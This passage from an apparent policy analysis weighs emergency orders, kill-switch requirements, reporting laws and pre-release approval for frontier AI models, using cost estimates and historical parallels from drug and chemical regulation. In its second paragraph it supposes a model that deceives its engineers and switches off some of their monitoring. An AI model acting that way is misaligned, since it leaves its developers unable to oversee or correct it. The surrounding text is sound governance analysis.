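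An emergency power costs less than approval because it delays only the models that alarm someone. Suppose that, on the earlier figures, reports and emergency orders together stop 45 percent of dangerous models, and that the Secretary shuts down 3 percent of all models for the full 135 days. The average cost is about $28 million per model, against $267 million for approval. The benefit over reporting alone is $250 million, so the net gain is $222 million, compared with $133 million for approval. Approval does better only if the chance of a hazard is above about 1.6 percent, or if emergency orders come too late so often that the combination stops fewer than about 36 percent of dangerous models.

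Orders could easily come too late. The bill allows them only when a catastrophic risk is "present or impending". A model that deceives its engineers and switches off some of their monitoring is worrying, but a judge might not find the danger imminent. The Secretary would have to argue that it was, using the same immature tests that make approval difficult. An administration that didn't want to embarrass a favoured company could also choose not to issue an order.

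The developer must also be physically able to obey the order. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced another bill with an emergency power in the same week, although the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the first bill's power unique. Their AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action. It would also require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Moran also wrote the AI Incident Reporting Act, so he has in effect proposed both reporting and emergency powers, but in separate bills.

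If Congress passed both emergency powers, it would have to reconcile them. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Secretary's order. This would make it harder to repeat the export controls of June 2026, though an administration could still try by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

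ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* also keeps an emergency power, with prompt court review, but adds federal safety standards that developers must meet at all times. The standards could help with slow-moving problems that never qualify as an emergency. The government would check compliance at first and hand the work to approved private firms as they develop. The Center for American Progress also wants court review, and suggests that Congress might be able to override a restriction, which after *Chadha* would require an ordinary law.

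None of these emergency powers can recall published weights. A legislature could address this by requiring approval before a company publishes the weights of a model that has shown dangerous abilities in tests. Models that the company can switch off later would be subject only to reporting and the emergency power. The approval rule would burden companies that publish their weights and the researchers and small businesses that use them. Ball worries that AI futures will go badly if only a few powerful organisations have access to the best models, and the rule would make such concentration more likely. It still seems better than requiring approval for every release, because it delays only those where a mistake would be permanent.

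### Whether reporting leads to approval

Some people support reporting because they expect it to lead to stronger rules, and others because they hope it will make stronger rules unnecessary. Both outcomes have occurred in American history.

Drug regulation began with disclosure. A 1906 law punished false labels and made companies list certain dangerous ingredients. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress added the 60-day review that thalidomide later nearly passed. Congress required full approval in 1962. Chemical regulation followed a similar path without a comparable disaster. From 1976 companies had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency 90 days before making a new chemical, and could go ahead if the agency didn't act. In 2016 Congress required the agency to make a decision on each new chemical before a company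 could make it. Approval came 56 years after disclosure for drugs and 40 years after notice for chemicals.

Before 1933, officials in many states could block share sales they considered unfair or too risky. In 1933 Congress passed a federal law requiring disclosure, but left the state reviews in place. In 1996 it barred states from reviewing the merits of shares listed on the main national exchanges, so disclosure replaced approval for those shares. A federal AI reporting law could have a similar effect if it overrode stronger state rules. The FRONTIER Act's list of blocked state duties doesn't mention licensing, so a state might still try to require licenses.

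AI policy has moved much faster than any of these. Amodei went from supporting transparency laws to asking for FAA-style approval in about a year. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give Congress, in less than a year, a plan that could include licensing. But the president could veto an approval law, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that Democratic bills could get a chilly response from the White House. A reporting law with an emergency power is easier to pass, but once it passes, legislators may feel they have dealt with AI and turn to something else.

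Congress could guard against this by making the reporting law expire after three or four years, which would force a new vote. It could also list in advance the findings that should reopen the question, such as a test in which a model gives novices serious help with a biological weapon. That wouldn't bind a later Congress, but members would find it awkward to ignore a warning sign they had chosen themselves.
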